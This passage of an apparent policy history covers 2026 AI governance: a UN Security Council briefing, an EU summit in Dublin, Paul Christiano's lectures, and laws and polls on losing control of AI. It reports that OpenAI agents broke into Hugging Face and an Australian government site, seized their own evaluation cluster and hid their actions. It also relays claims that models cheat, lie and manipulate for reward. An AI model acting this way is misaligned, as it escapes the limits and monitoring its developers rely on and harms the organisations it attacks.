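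The United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General* records that by September 2025 speakers at the Security Council were describing AI as an existential threat, but mainly because people might misuse it or turn it into a weapon. Newsday likewise reported fears of "nefarious hands" and military use. One of the speakers was António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders and would invite Hinton to Dublin a year later. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, found it somewhat ironic that a body whose permanent members reflect the world of 1945 was debating a technology that changes faster than diplomats can agree.

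Circumstances were different in 2026 because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer and the heads of both companies now sat before the Council.

### What the company heads asked for

Amodei said that two risks were grave enough for the Council's attention, the misuse of AI models and the loss of control over them. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) lists three of his suggestions, and Hürriyet Daily News (2026) adds the fourth:

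1. Governments make narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
2. They build methods of evaluating models that keep up with the technology.
3. They set common standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse.
4. They report serious safety incidents to one another.

The ban would be the easiest to agree on and would probably change the least, since a treaty from the 1970s already forbids biological weapons however a country makes them. The testing standards come closest to addressing loss of control, but they don't settle what happens to a model that fails. None of the four would limit how fast companies develop AI, although Amodei had argued for such a limit in his essay 11 days earlier. He may have thought the Security Council was the wrong place to ask for one because the United States and China both hold a veto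 there.

He also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make sure each system it releases is safe. Read literally, that is a stronger promise than the company made in its February 2026 policy. A diplomat who heard the speech would have no reason to know that the policy does not commit Anthropic to delay when a less careful competitor is close behind.

Altman put the danger more starkly. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI." But his requests were vaguer than Amodei's and included no specific steps for governments to take. He wanted accountable governments to shape the most important decisions, which "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and he hoped that rival countries would cooperate as they had over earlier technologies. He also said that no person, company or country should be able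 to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on others.

Delangue ran Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked, and he was the least alarmed of the three. He asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, but he thought the biggest risk was that only a few companies or countries would have powerful AI. He objected to "fear-based narratives" and science-fiction imagery. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

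His preference for open models suits his company, which hosts them. Still, his story complicates the case for tighter safeguards, because a model that refuses to help an attacker may also refuse to help the defender. His own remedy is difficult too, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

Bengio said governments should not accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, because "the race is not a law of nature", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He said the race results from choices, including the companies' own. He is right that no outside force compels Anthropic or OpenAI to train its next model, but a prisoner's dilemma also consists of choices and is still hard to leave. Bengio seems to accept this, since he asked governments for binding international rules rather than relying on the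 companies to become braver. His point matters more for deciding who is responsible, because a company that chose to race can't excuse a careless release by saying that it had to.

### How the four governments answered

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or to create new global institutions. He wanted the UN to help countries build their own expertise by sharing best practices. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said. That is a fair warning to anyone drafting detailed global rules, but Amodei could have used it to argue for slowing down, because the companies don't fully understand their models either.

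Trump had set out the policy the day before in his General Assembly speech, where he also promoted the term "super intelligence". He rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, Arab News reports. He said his government would encourage AI and "not rein it in", though the Justice Department would watch it closely. He also claimed that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", and he treated the lead as something to keep, without connecting it to safety.

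China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and international cooperation. He also criticized the United States without naming it, warning against "a petty us-vs.-them clique" and against powers that seek "digital hegemony". He recommended open models, which Chinese developers release in large numbers. None of his proposals reported in the press would have required Chinese laboratories to change what they do.

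Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, went furthest in accepting the warning. He said the company heads were telling governments that preventing disaster could not be left to them, and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. The plan's weakness is that the G20 normally works by consensus and includes the United States, whose representative had just told the Council not to set up global rules. Andy Burnham later called his version of the British plan the Manchester Compact.

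France convened the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. He compared AI to the disobedient computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and said countries must regulate AI as they had regulated the atom. Nineteen months earlier, France had hosted the summit whose declaration left out loss of control.

dpa-AFX reports that members disagreed about how the world should respond. Neither that account nor Hürriyet Daily News mentions a vote or a resolution, and none seems to have followed. An American veto would probably have stopped any resolution that set up the kind of body Kratsios rejected.

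### The scientific panel and the leaders' speeches

The week had begun with a warning from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the panel's members said on 21 September that existing safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthony Aguirre had reason to welcome the warning, since he is president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter of 2023 and the call for a ban on superintelligence.

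The panel cannot bind any government, but its existence doesn't depend on US support, because no country has a veto in the General Assembly. That gives it an advantage over the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition the United States declined to back.

Bengio co-chairs the panel, leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and co-chairs the World Economic Forum's council on AGI. A minister who hears of the danger from all three might take them for separate confirmations, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same scientist helps lead each one. Their findings are not simply his opinion, since many other experts contribute.

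Also on 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 governments in declaring that people must keep control of AI, Aguirre notes. The group made up about one in nine UN members. On 22 September António Guterres, the departing secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" in his last address to the assembled leaders, a phrase close to the one AI company employees had used in their July letter. Emmanuel Macron and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also pressed for stronger controls.

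Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. Such a break-in gives a leader a concrete reason to want rules for agents, whether or not they believe in superintelligence.

Other leaders who spoke of human control were concerned about a different problem, autonomous weapons. Guterres warned of "killer robots", and Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield in Ukraine. A drone that selects its own target may be doing exactly what its army wants, whereas an agent that escapes from a test is acting against its developers' wishes. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore fail to address escaping agents, and a rule for laboratories would not address the drone.

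Aguirre credited "dozens of leaders" with demanding action on the uncontrollable systems that Silicon Valley is racing to build, though some of them may have been talking about weapons. He found the calls for pacing welcome but too general. He wanted each country to license AI systems before development as well as before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and shut companies that failed basic safety requirements out of its market. Even a country with no frontier developer of its own could take the last step, provided its market was big enough for the companies to care.

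### Paul Christiano's three lectures

That November, Hinton hosted three evening lectures in Toronto by Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the US government's AI centre and now heads the Alignment Research Center. On 11 November, Hinton promised to pass the warning on to government leaders that Friday, the day of the EU leaders' meeting in Dublin.

Christiano spoke for himself and not for the OpenAI Foundation, on whose board he sits. His central claim is that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Each lecture took one part of the argument:

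1. AI systems might try to take over because developers train them to get high scores. Models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get those scores, and when developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly.
2. They might succeed because AI is about to automate AI research. Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two, and perhaps billions of agents that outperform the best people at almost everything. These could have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons, and switching them off would be harder than it sounds.
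3. Governments and companies should respond at once with openness, shared safety standards and international coordination. He thinks they should probably slow down now, until they have the institutions to brake harder later.

He sees a meaningful risk within six to twelve months, though he thinks much of the danger lies further ahead. He believes an out-of-control swarm of models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. Even with realistic policies, not just in the all-out race for which he gives even odds, he considers the risk "exceptionally high". He told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

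Christiano admits that he has no quantitative model or set of similar past events to draw on, so someone else might reasonably say 10 per cent or 90. His reasons are therefore more useful than his figures. His best-supported reason is a comparison with the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents took over the computer cluster running their own evaluation. He thinks they followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that they did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

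Those are large exceptions, and LeCun would probably say that they are the whole difference between a security failure and a catastrophe. Christiano replies that the training that produces the early steps could also produce the later ones, and that nobody has a reliable fix. The dates are easier to doubt than the mechanism, because they depend on AI research speeding up sharply in 2027 and 2028. They are also easier to check, since the leaders Hinton briefed should be able to see by the end of 2027 whether that acceleration has begun.

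### Hinton and Mensch in Dublin

In his invitation letter, António Costa told EU leaders that "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level, is now needed", according to The Indian Express' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit*. His reasons were the speed of AI development, the opportunities it offers, and its effect on economies and societies. The meeting was informal, a format that the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* describes as suited to open discussion and strategic reflection, so there was no reason to expect a law or treaty from it.

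The official agenda divided the subject into two sessions. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, joined the one on competitiveness. Hinton joined the one on society, safety, security and trust, which also had to cover children's rights, elections and jobs.

According to Infocom (2026), a Greek technology publication, officials used the preparatory note to draw the leaders' attention to Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers for computing power, advanced models, chips, cloud services and software. They also asked how public purchasing could help European companies grow. The dangers they covered included disinformation, foreign interference in elections, privacy violations, discrimination and cyberattacks on essential services. All of these involve people misusing AI or systems that treat people badly, and a government could deal with them all without considering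 whether a model might resist its developers.

Before the meeting Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that leaders would discuss the possibility of AI escaping control, according to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen*. Afterwards she confirmed that they had talked about controlling the advanced systems now in development, and said that Hinton had urged Europe to lead the creation of a global system of governance. Interfax's *Лидеры стран ЕС обсудили в Дублине контроль передовых систем ИИ* reports that she found the discussion interesting and defended the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. She said people now praise the Act after once accusing it of stifling innovation. Costa argued that experience with the Act would help the EU shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

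According to a Politico account relayed in Romanian by Antena 3, Hinton warned the leaders that AI might outgrow people's ability to control it. He gave his usual 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction, this time over the coming decades. A European official said the conversation alternated between the threat to humanity's existence and the economic benefits. It soon moved on to Ukraine. Politico relied partly on unnamed officials, and the public statements show what leaders wanted to announce, so the private discussion may have been more serious than either suggests.

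Mensch's message was easier to act on. He told the leaders that Europe had all the technology and talent to lead the AI race and now needed speed, money and close coordination, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). Arab News' *EU leaders to hold first ever talks on AI in Dublin* reports that his company had opposed the American chief executives' calls to slow down and urged Europe to press ahead. Macron, who had asked in New York for stronger controls, said after the meeting that there was "no time to lose" and that Europe should invest more, decide faster and give its companies their first big contracts. Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, said she hated "the mantra that Europe has somehow lost the AI race".

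Most of the numbers that day were about investment too. Von der Leyen estimated that technological sovereignty would cost at least €500 billion, and Report's *Costa* (2026) lists chips, computing capacity and advanced models among what the money would fund. She also expected to mobilise about €30 billion for seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for training and running AI. The Indian Express notes that the gigafactories were not yet fully under way because member states were fighting over the EU's next budget.

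The third subject was Ukraine, which officials had added to the agenda after American envoys flew to Dublin from talks in Moscow. Euronews' *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026) predicted that the dispute over Europe's negotiator would dominate the day. Andris Kulbergs, the Latvian prime minister, said on arrival that there were much more important things than AI. Whatever he thought of Hinton's estimate, that priority was understandable for Latvia, with a war on the EU's border and peace talks about to start.

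| Subject | What came out of Dublin | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI | An estimate of at least €500 billion | A financing proposal promised for the late-November summit |
| Control of advanced AI | A promise to promote international standards | No separate step announced; leaders return to AI on 5 February 2027 |
| AI and jobs | Agreement that it matters to Europe's social model | The 2027 Social Summit |
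| Ukraine | A joint European negotiating team | New sanctions and a plan to fund Ukraine in 2027 |

The negotiating team was the most concrete thing the leaders agreed on. The Brussels Times reports that the February meeting will take place at Alden Biesen, a castle in Belgium.

The proposal closest to Hinton's concern came from Estonia and Finland. Before the meeting, they wrote to the other governments asking for EU-level arrangements for responding to serious AI incidents. They also called for Europe to develop advanced AI. A shared procedure would have been useful when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, since the first government to notice such an attack may not be the one that can stop it. Costa and von der Leyen do not appear to have taken up the proposal in public afterwards.

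### Why the warning went further in New York

The reception differed partly because of who spoke. In New York, two of the leading developers said that their own products might become uncontrollable, and Miliband built his argument on that admission. In Dublin, the only developer in the room ran a company that was trying to catch up, and he wanted to go faster. Hinton is at least as eminent as Amodei and has less to gain, but he could not offer to let inspectors into a laboratory or to delay a model.

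The setting probably mattered more, and France is the best evidence because it took part in both meetings. Barrot sat in a council that deals with threats to peace, where members naturally ask what the threat is and who should restrain it. Macron sat among leaders who decide on budgets and who had just heard about dependence on foreign suppliers. That dependence was already having practical effects, since a Microsoft failure had disrupted the EU's own institutions on the day before and the day of the meeting. France could call for AI to be regulated like the atom in September and for faster investment in November without feeling that it had changed its mind.

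It was also less risky to accept the warning at the Security Council. A minister who calls for global standards there knows that the United States will block them, and so risks little by asking. EU leaders have a budget to allocate and a large market to regulate, and any money they spend on AI safety can't go to chips, farms or Ukraine.

Europe's position in the race also favors investment over restraint. Slowing Mistral down would do little to make American or Chinese models safer, so a European leader can believe Hinton and still think the danger is for others to fix. Investment is something the EU can do by itself. But if the money produces another frontier developer, the race gains a competitor, which increases the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Costa and von der Leyen spoke of safety and catching up as compatible goals, and did not publicly address how catching up might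 undermine safety.

The EU leaders' muted response to Hinton might reflect confidence in existing law as much as indifference to the risk. They already had the AI Act and a code of practice that covers loss of control, while the governments in New York were mostly asking for rules that did not exist. Von der Leyen's remarks suggest that she believed Europe had begun regulating AI before anyone else.

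Dublin is nonetheless an important case because it shows that hearing from the right scientist does not always persuade leaders. Sunak's conversion, Miliband's speech and Burnham's warning would, on their own, suggest otherwise. The EU's leaders heard from Hinton in person, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, at a meeting that was meant to be about AI. They listened, but most of what they announced would have made sense without his warning. In New York, the government with the most power over frontier developers heard the warning and refused to act through the UN, so that meeting was not a clear success either. At Alden Biesen in February, EU leaders could still agree on the incident procedure that Estonia and Finland want, which would cost very little of the €500 billion.

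## Counts, surveys and laws: has attention shifted?

A history built from summits and hearings can exaggerate how far an idea has spread, because these events enter the record when something happens at them. Counts of what legislators say, surveys of officials and voters, and the text of laws are a useful check. They leave little doubt that politicians talk about AI more than they did in 2023, but the evidence that politicians talk more about losing control of it is much weaker. California, New York and the European Union now have rules that mention loss of control, though most of the duties are to explain and report.

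### Counting "artificial intelligence"

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI publishes the best-known count in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The institute searched the proceedings of legislatures in 75 countries and territories for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found it in 1,557 sessions in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, a rise of 21.3 per cent. The 2024 figure was more than nine times that of 2016. Mentions in US congressional committee reports also rose, to 136 in the Congress of 2023–24, 83.8 per cent more than in the previous one.

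Stanford HAI counted each legislative session that mentioned AI once, so a passing mention by one member counts as much as a full day's debate. Legislatures that publish the records of many committees probably have higher counts too, which may be why Spain came first in 2024 with 314 sessions, more than twice as many as Ireland in second place. Stanford HAI also found that countries whose legislators discuss AI more tend to pass more laws on it. But Britain, which had the second-highest total of such sessions between 2016 and 2024, still has no law on frontier AI.

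Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) instead counts witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. There were 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023, when Sam Altman first testified, and 102 in 2025. By this measure, Congress paid less attention to AI in 2025 than in 2023. The report sorts the witnesses into 12 subjects, led by general AI governance with 113 witnesses since 2017 and national security with 74. It has no category for loss of control, so Stuart Russell, who testified about keeping power over machines forever, was presumably counted under governance with witnesses who discussed unrelated topics.

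In the same data, industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 per cent in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37 per cent in the current one, while the universities' share fell from 26 to 15 per cent and the government's from 35 to 10 per cent. Senators who hear about loss of control are therefore increasingly likely to hear about it from a company, as Rishi Sunak and Andy Burnham did.

The number of regulations can also stay level while policy reverses. US federal agencies issued 59 AI-related regulations in 2024 and 58 in 2025, according to the two editions of the index. Over the same period, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of advanced models to report to the government.

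### What the extra talk is about

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, the political scientists Chueri and Törnberg (2026) come closer to measuring what legislators say. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, from 2023 to April 2026, and used a language model to sort them, after checking that its coding was reliable. Over that period, speeches that mentioned AI rose from 1.06 to 1.70 per cent of the total, and the share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent.

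Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all speeches that were about AI and work, which rose from about 0.19 to 0.57 per cent. That rise accounts for three-fifths of the whole increase in talk about AI. Speeches on every other aspect of AI rose only from 0.87 to 1.13 per cent, and these include speeches on schools, hospitals, faked images, weapons and data centres as well as loss of control. Even if legislators doubled or tripled what they said about loss of control, a count of speeches on AI would barely change.

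Although speakers talked more about AI, most of their proposals on AI and work (55.2 per cent) were for investment and help with adoption, while 21.8 per cent were for regulation or restriction. Governing parties were more likely than the opposition to describe AI as an opportunity. Similarly, in Britain, ControlAI won over backbenchers much faster than ministers. Chueri and Törnberg also found that the radical right mostly sides with business-friendly parties on AI and work, so Steve Bannon's support for a ban on superintelligence looks unusual by international standards.

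Few studies of news and public debate separate kinds of risk. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, cites work by Fast and Horvitz on 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, which found growing concern about losing control. Their data end in 2016, so this growth began years before ChatGPT. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), which used hand-coded Swedish opinion pieces, found that writers stressed short-term risks more after ChatGPT came out but said little about long-term ones. Academics led that debate and politicians followed. Swedish politicians in those years could have discussed AI often without encountering the argument about losing control.

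### Why a better search term is hard to find

Searching for "superintelligence", "loss of control" or "existential risk" instead is the obvious remedy, but nobody seems to have published such a count for Congress or the UK Parliament. The results would also be harder to interpret than one might expect.

A search for "loss of control" also finds documents about cars, aircraft and public spending. Sunak and Harris used "existential" to mean different things. "Superintelligence" was the most precise of the three terms until September 2026, when American officials began using it for all AI. A search of US records would now find it in documents about ordinary chatbots and chip exports, so a count from October can't be compared with one from August. To build a continuous series, a researcher would have to read each passage and decide what the speaker meant.

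In Britain the word has kept its older meaning, but a count of its use there would partly measure ControlAI's campaigning. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, told the Lords on 8 January 2026 that superintelligence was the most pressing issue facing humanity, and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech, as Parallel Parliament records. The peer who opened a separate debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, also thanked ControlAI for its support. The speeches show real attention, since the peers chose to give them, but speeches that trace back to a few campaigners are weaker evidence of a change of mood than the same number arising separately.

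Ministers' answers would also add to the count, because a minister has to repeat the word to reply. On 26 January Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Eight days later Lord Leong, also speaking for the government, said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security. Both pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute. Their answers are mentions in the sense used here, because neither said what the government thought.

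For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the author used Anthropic's Claude in January 2026 to look up what every member of Congress had said about AI, and OpenAI's GPT-4o to score the results. Claude found no substantial statement by 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Roughly 20 members, from both parties, seemed to take AGI seriously, though most of those who worried about human extinction were Democrats. Members of both parties often discussed AI in terms of competition with China.

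The post lists 21 members who take AGI seriously and describes seven of them as mainly concerned with the race against China. So for a third of the group, believing in AGI was a reason to go faster. This fits the way politicians in Washington accepted the researchers' claim about a race more easily than their claim about danger.

The author calls the scores noisy, and some of the quotations show why. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is on the list for saying that AI will probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies, but someone unfamiliar with AGI might say the same. The models may also have missed members who say little in public, and one of the two models belongs to a company with an interest in the result. Still, the quotations are useful for testing search terms. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, compared the arrival of AI to that of our ancestors among the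 Neanderthals. He was plainly talking about losing control, but he used none of the three phrases. In the passages quoted, only Don Beyer and Jill Tokuda, two of the 21 members, used any of them, so a keyword search would have missed most of the group.

All of these figures also predate the attack on Hugging Face. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that by September 2026 members of both parties were floating proposals amid concern about developers losing control of their models. Not every proposal that followed the attack was a response to it. On 21 July, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to create a testing framework for frontier models (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack the same day, so Warner must have begun the bill before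 he could have known who was behind it.

### What officials and voters tell pollsters

Surveys measure people's views more directly than word counts do. The best evidence on officials would be an annual poll of national legislators with the same questions about losing control of AI each year. The closest available evidence is a survey of American local officials that Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues ran in 2022 and again in 2023, with results reported in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025).

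ChatGPT came out between the survey's two waves, so the results offer a rare before-and-after comparison. Most officials supported government oversight of AI. Democrats supported it more consistently, but support among Republicans grew to a majority between 2022 and 2023. The main harms officials expected were more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Republicans therefore changed their position on regulation, but there is little sign that fear of losing control was the cause. City and county officials also have no power over frontier developers, though some will go on to state legislatures and Congress. The second wave was in 2023, so the survey doesn't cover later events.

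The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, released the most relevant poll of the public in October 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

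That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because respondents had no obvious reason to say no. The pollsters mentioned no downside, such as slower medical research or a smaller lead over China. About as many people wanted the government to protect workers, and "human control" may have meant different things to different respondents. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* after telling the reporters that his chief concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

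The comparison between answers is stronger evidence. The pollsters asked in the same way about the importance of several goals, so a general tendency to call things important should have raised the ratings for all of them. But slightly less than half of respondents gave competing with China the same importance, far fewer than wanted human control. Congress nearly reverses that order. Republican voters cared more than Democrats about China, and only about half of them thought AI was moving too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats. But most people in both parties wanted AI kept under human control, so a Republican senator who supports a testing law would not obviously be defying his voters.

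A CBS News poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September, reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found a similar preference for slowing AI down over stopping it. Respondents also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China, so Amodei and Trump could each cite part of the poll. The United States could slow down and stay ahead if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were large enough. Otherwise people would have to choose, and the poll doesn't show which goal they would give up.

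News organisations ran both polls, so no campaign chose the wording. But a single poll can't show that opinion has moved, and these two followed some of the heaviest coverage the subject has ever had. Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that five headlines were enough to raise concern about existential risk. A month of warnings from Hinton, Amodei and Coxon could have done the same, and the effect may fade. Surveys of chief executives at Davos and elsewhere had problems with their own wording. Politicians can at least learn from the public polls that a position in favour of control would be popular, which may matter more to them than whether that support is new.

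### From "AI laws" to laws about control

Counts of laws have the same weakness as counts of words. Stanford HAI counts any act whose final text contains "artificial intelligence" as AI-related, and by that measure American states passed 49 AI-related laws in 2023, 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025. California's law on frontier models adds one to the 2025 total, and so does Montana's Right to Compute Act, which protects people from government limits on their use of computers and AI. The Montana act also contains a small rule about human control, requiring that people be able to override AI systems running critical infrastructure.

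Stanford HAI also highlights four recent national laws, from the United States, Italy, Japan and South Korea. Its summaries of them mention faked intimate images, copyright, research and public trust, but not losing control of a model. That subject appears instead in three sets of rules for the largest developers.

The European Union has the broadest law, the AI Act. Since August 2025 it has required companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The code of practice, which explains how to comply, lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must examine. The other three are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't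 sign has to satisfy the Act in some other way.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, includes a model evading its developer's or user's control among catastrophic risks if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing such risks, including those from models that only their own staff use. They must also report certain incidents to the state, including loss of control that causes death or injury. The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers much less time to report incidents.

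| | Who is covered | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce the risk; report serious incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
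| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three are full commitments because they put legal duties on developers, but the American fines are small. By the end of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year, or more than $1 million an hour. The maximum European fine would be about $300 million on a year's turnover at that rate.

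The attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow the definitions are. Nobody has reported that OpenAI's agents injured anyone or did a billion dollars of damage, so under California's law the attack could count as a reportable incident mainly through a clause on deception. That clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, except in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The agents did hide what they were doing, but they were taking part in a cyber evaluation, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the clause applies. Lawmakers wrote the definition before the attack, and it may not cover the event that did most to make others take the subject seriously.

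### Do any of these laws slow the race?

None of them limits speed in the way that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei has asked Congress for would. The European code comes closest, because its signatories promise to develop and release a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to review by the Commission's AI Office. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments also set their own thresholds, but now a regulator can ask questions and impose a fine.

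California nearly adopted a stronger law. Exactly a year before he signed SB 53, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to test frontier models for safety before releasing them, according to Stanford HAI. He thought its standards were excessive, and critics feared it would stifle development. SB 53 lets a developer release a model it considers dangerous, as long as it has been open about its plans and kept to them. The developer can also change those plans. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, the law required it only to publish the new policy and give its reasons, which it did.

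Disclosure could still affect the race indirectly. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team cuts its precautions because it fears what a competitor will do. If every large developer has to publish its safety plan, each can see whether the others have weakened theirs, and a careful company has less need to assume that they have. Disclosure could also intensify the race if a published report shows that a competitor is close behind. That risk is smaller for incident reports, which go to the state and not to competitors.

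The laws also put the same duties on most large developers, so a careful developer doesn't lose customers by writing a safety plan. California's revenue threshold exempts small firms, which answers part of the complaint that regulation protects incumbents. But it also exempts a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell from most of the duties, even if that laboratory is racing towards superintelligence as fast as any other. None of the three laws covers a Chinese developer that stays out of these markets, and none deals with competition between countries.

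The White House has used the race as an argument against the state laws. In December 2025 it ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and tied some federal funding to whether states held back from regulating AI. Stanford HAI's list of the subjects that the order left to the states includes child safety, data centres and the states' own purchases of AI, but not catastrophic risk. The order's stated aim was to strengthen American dominance in AI, so the administration was treating even a duty to publish a safety plan as a possible handicap.
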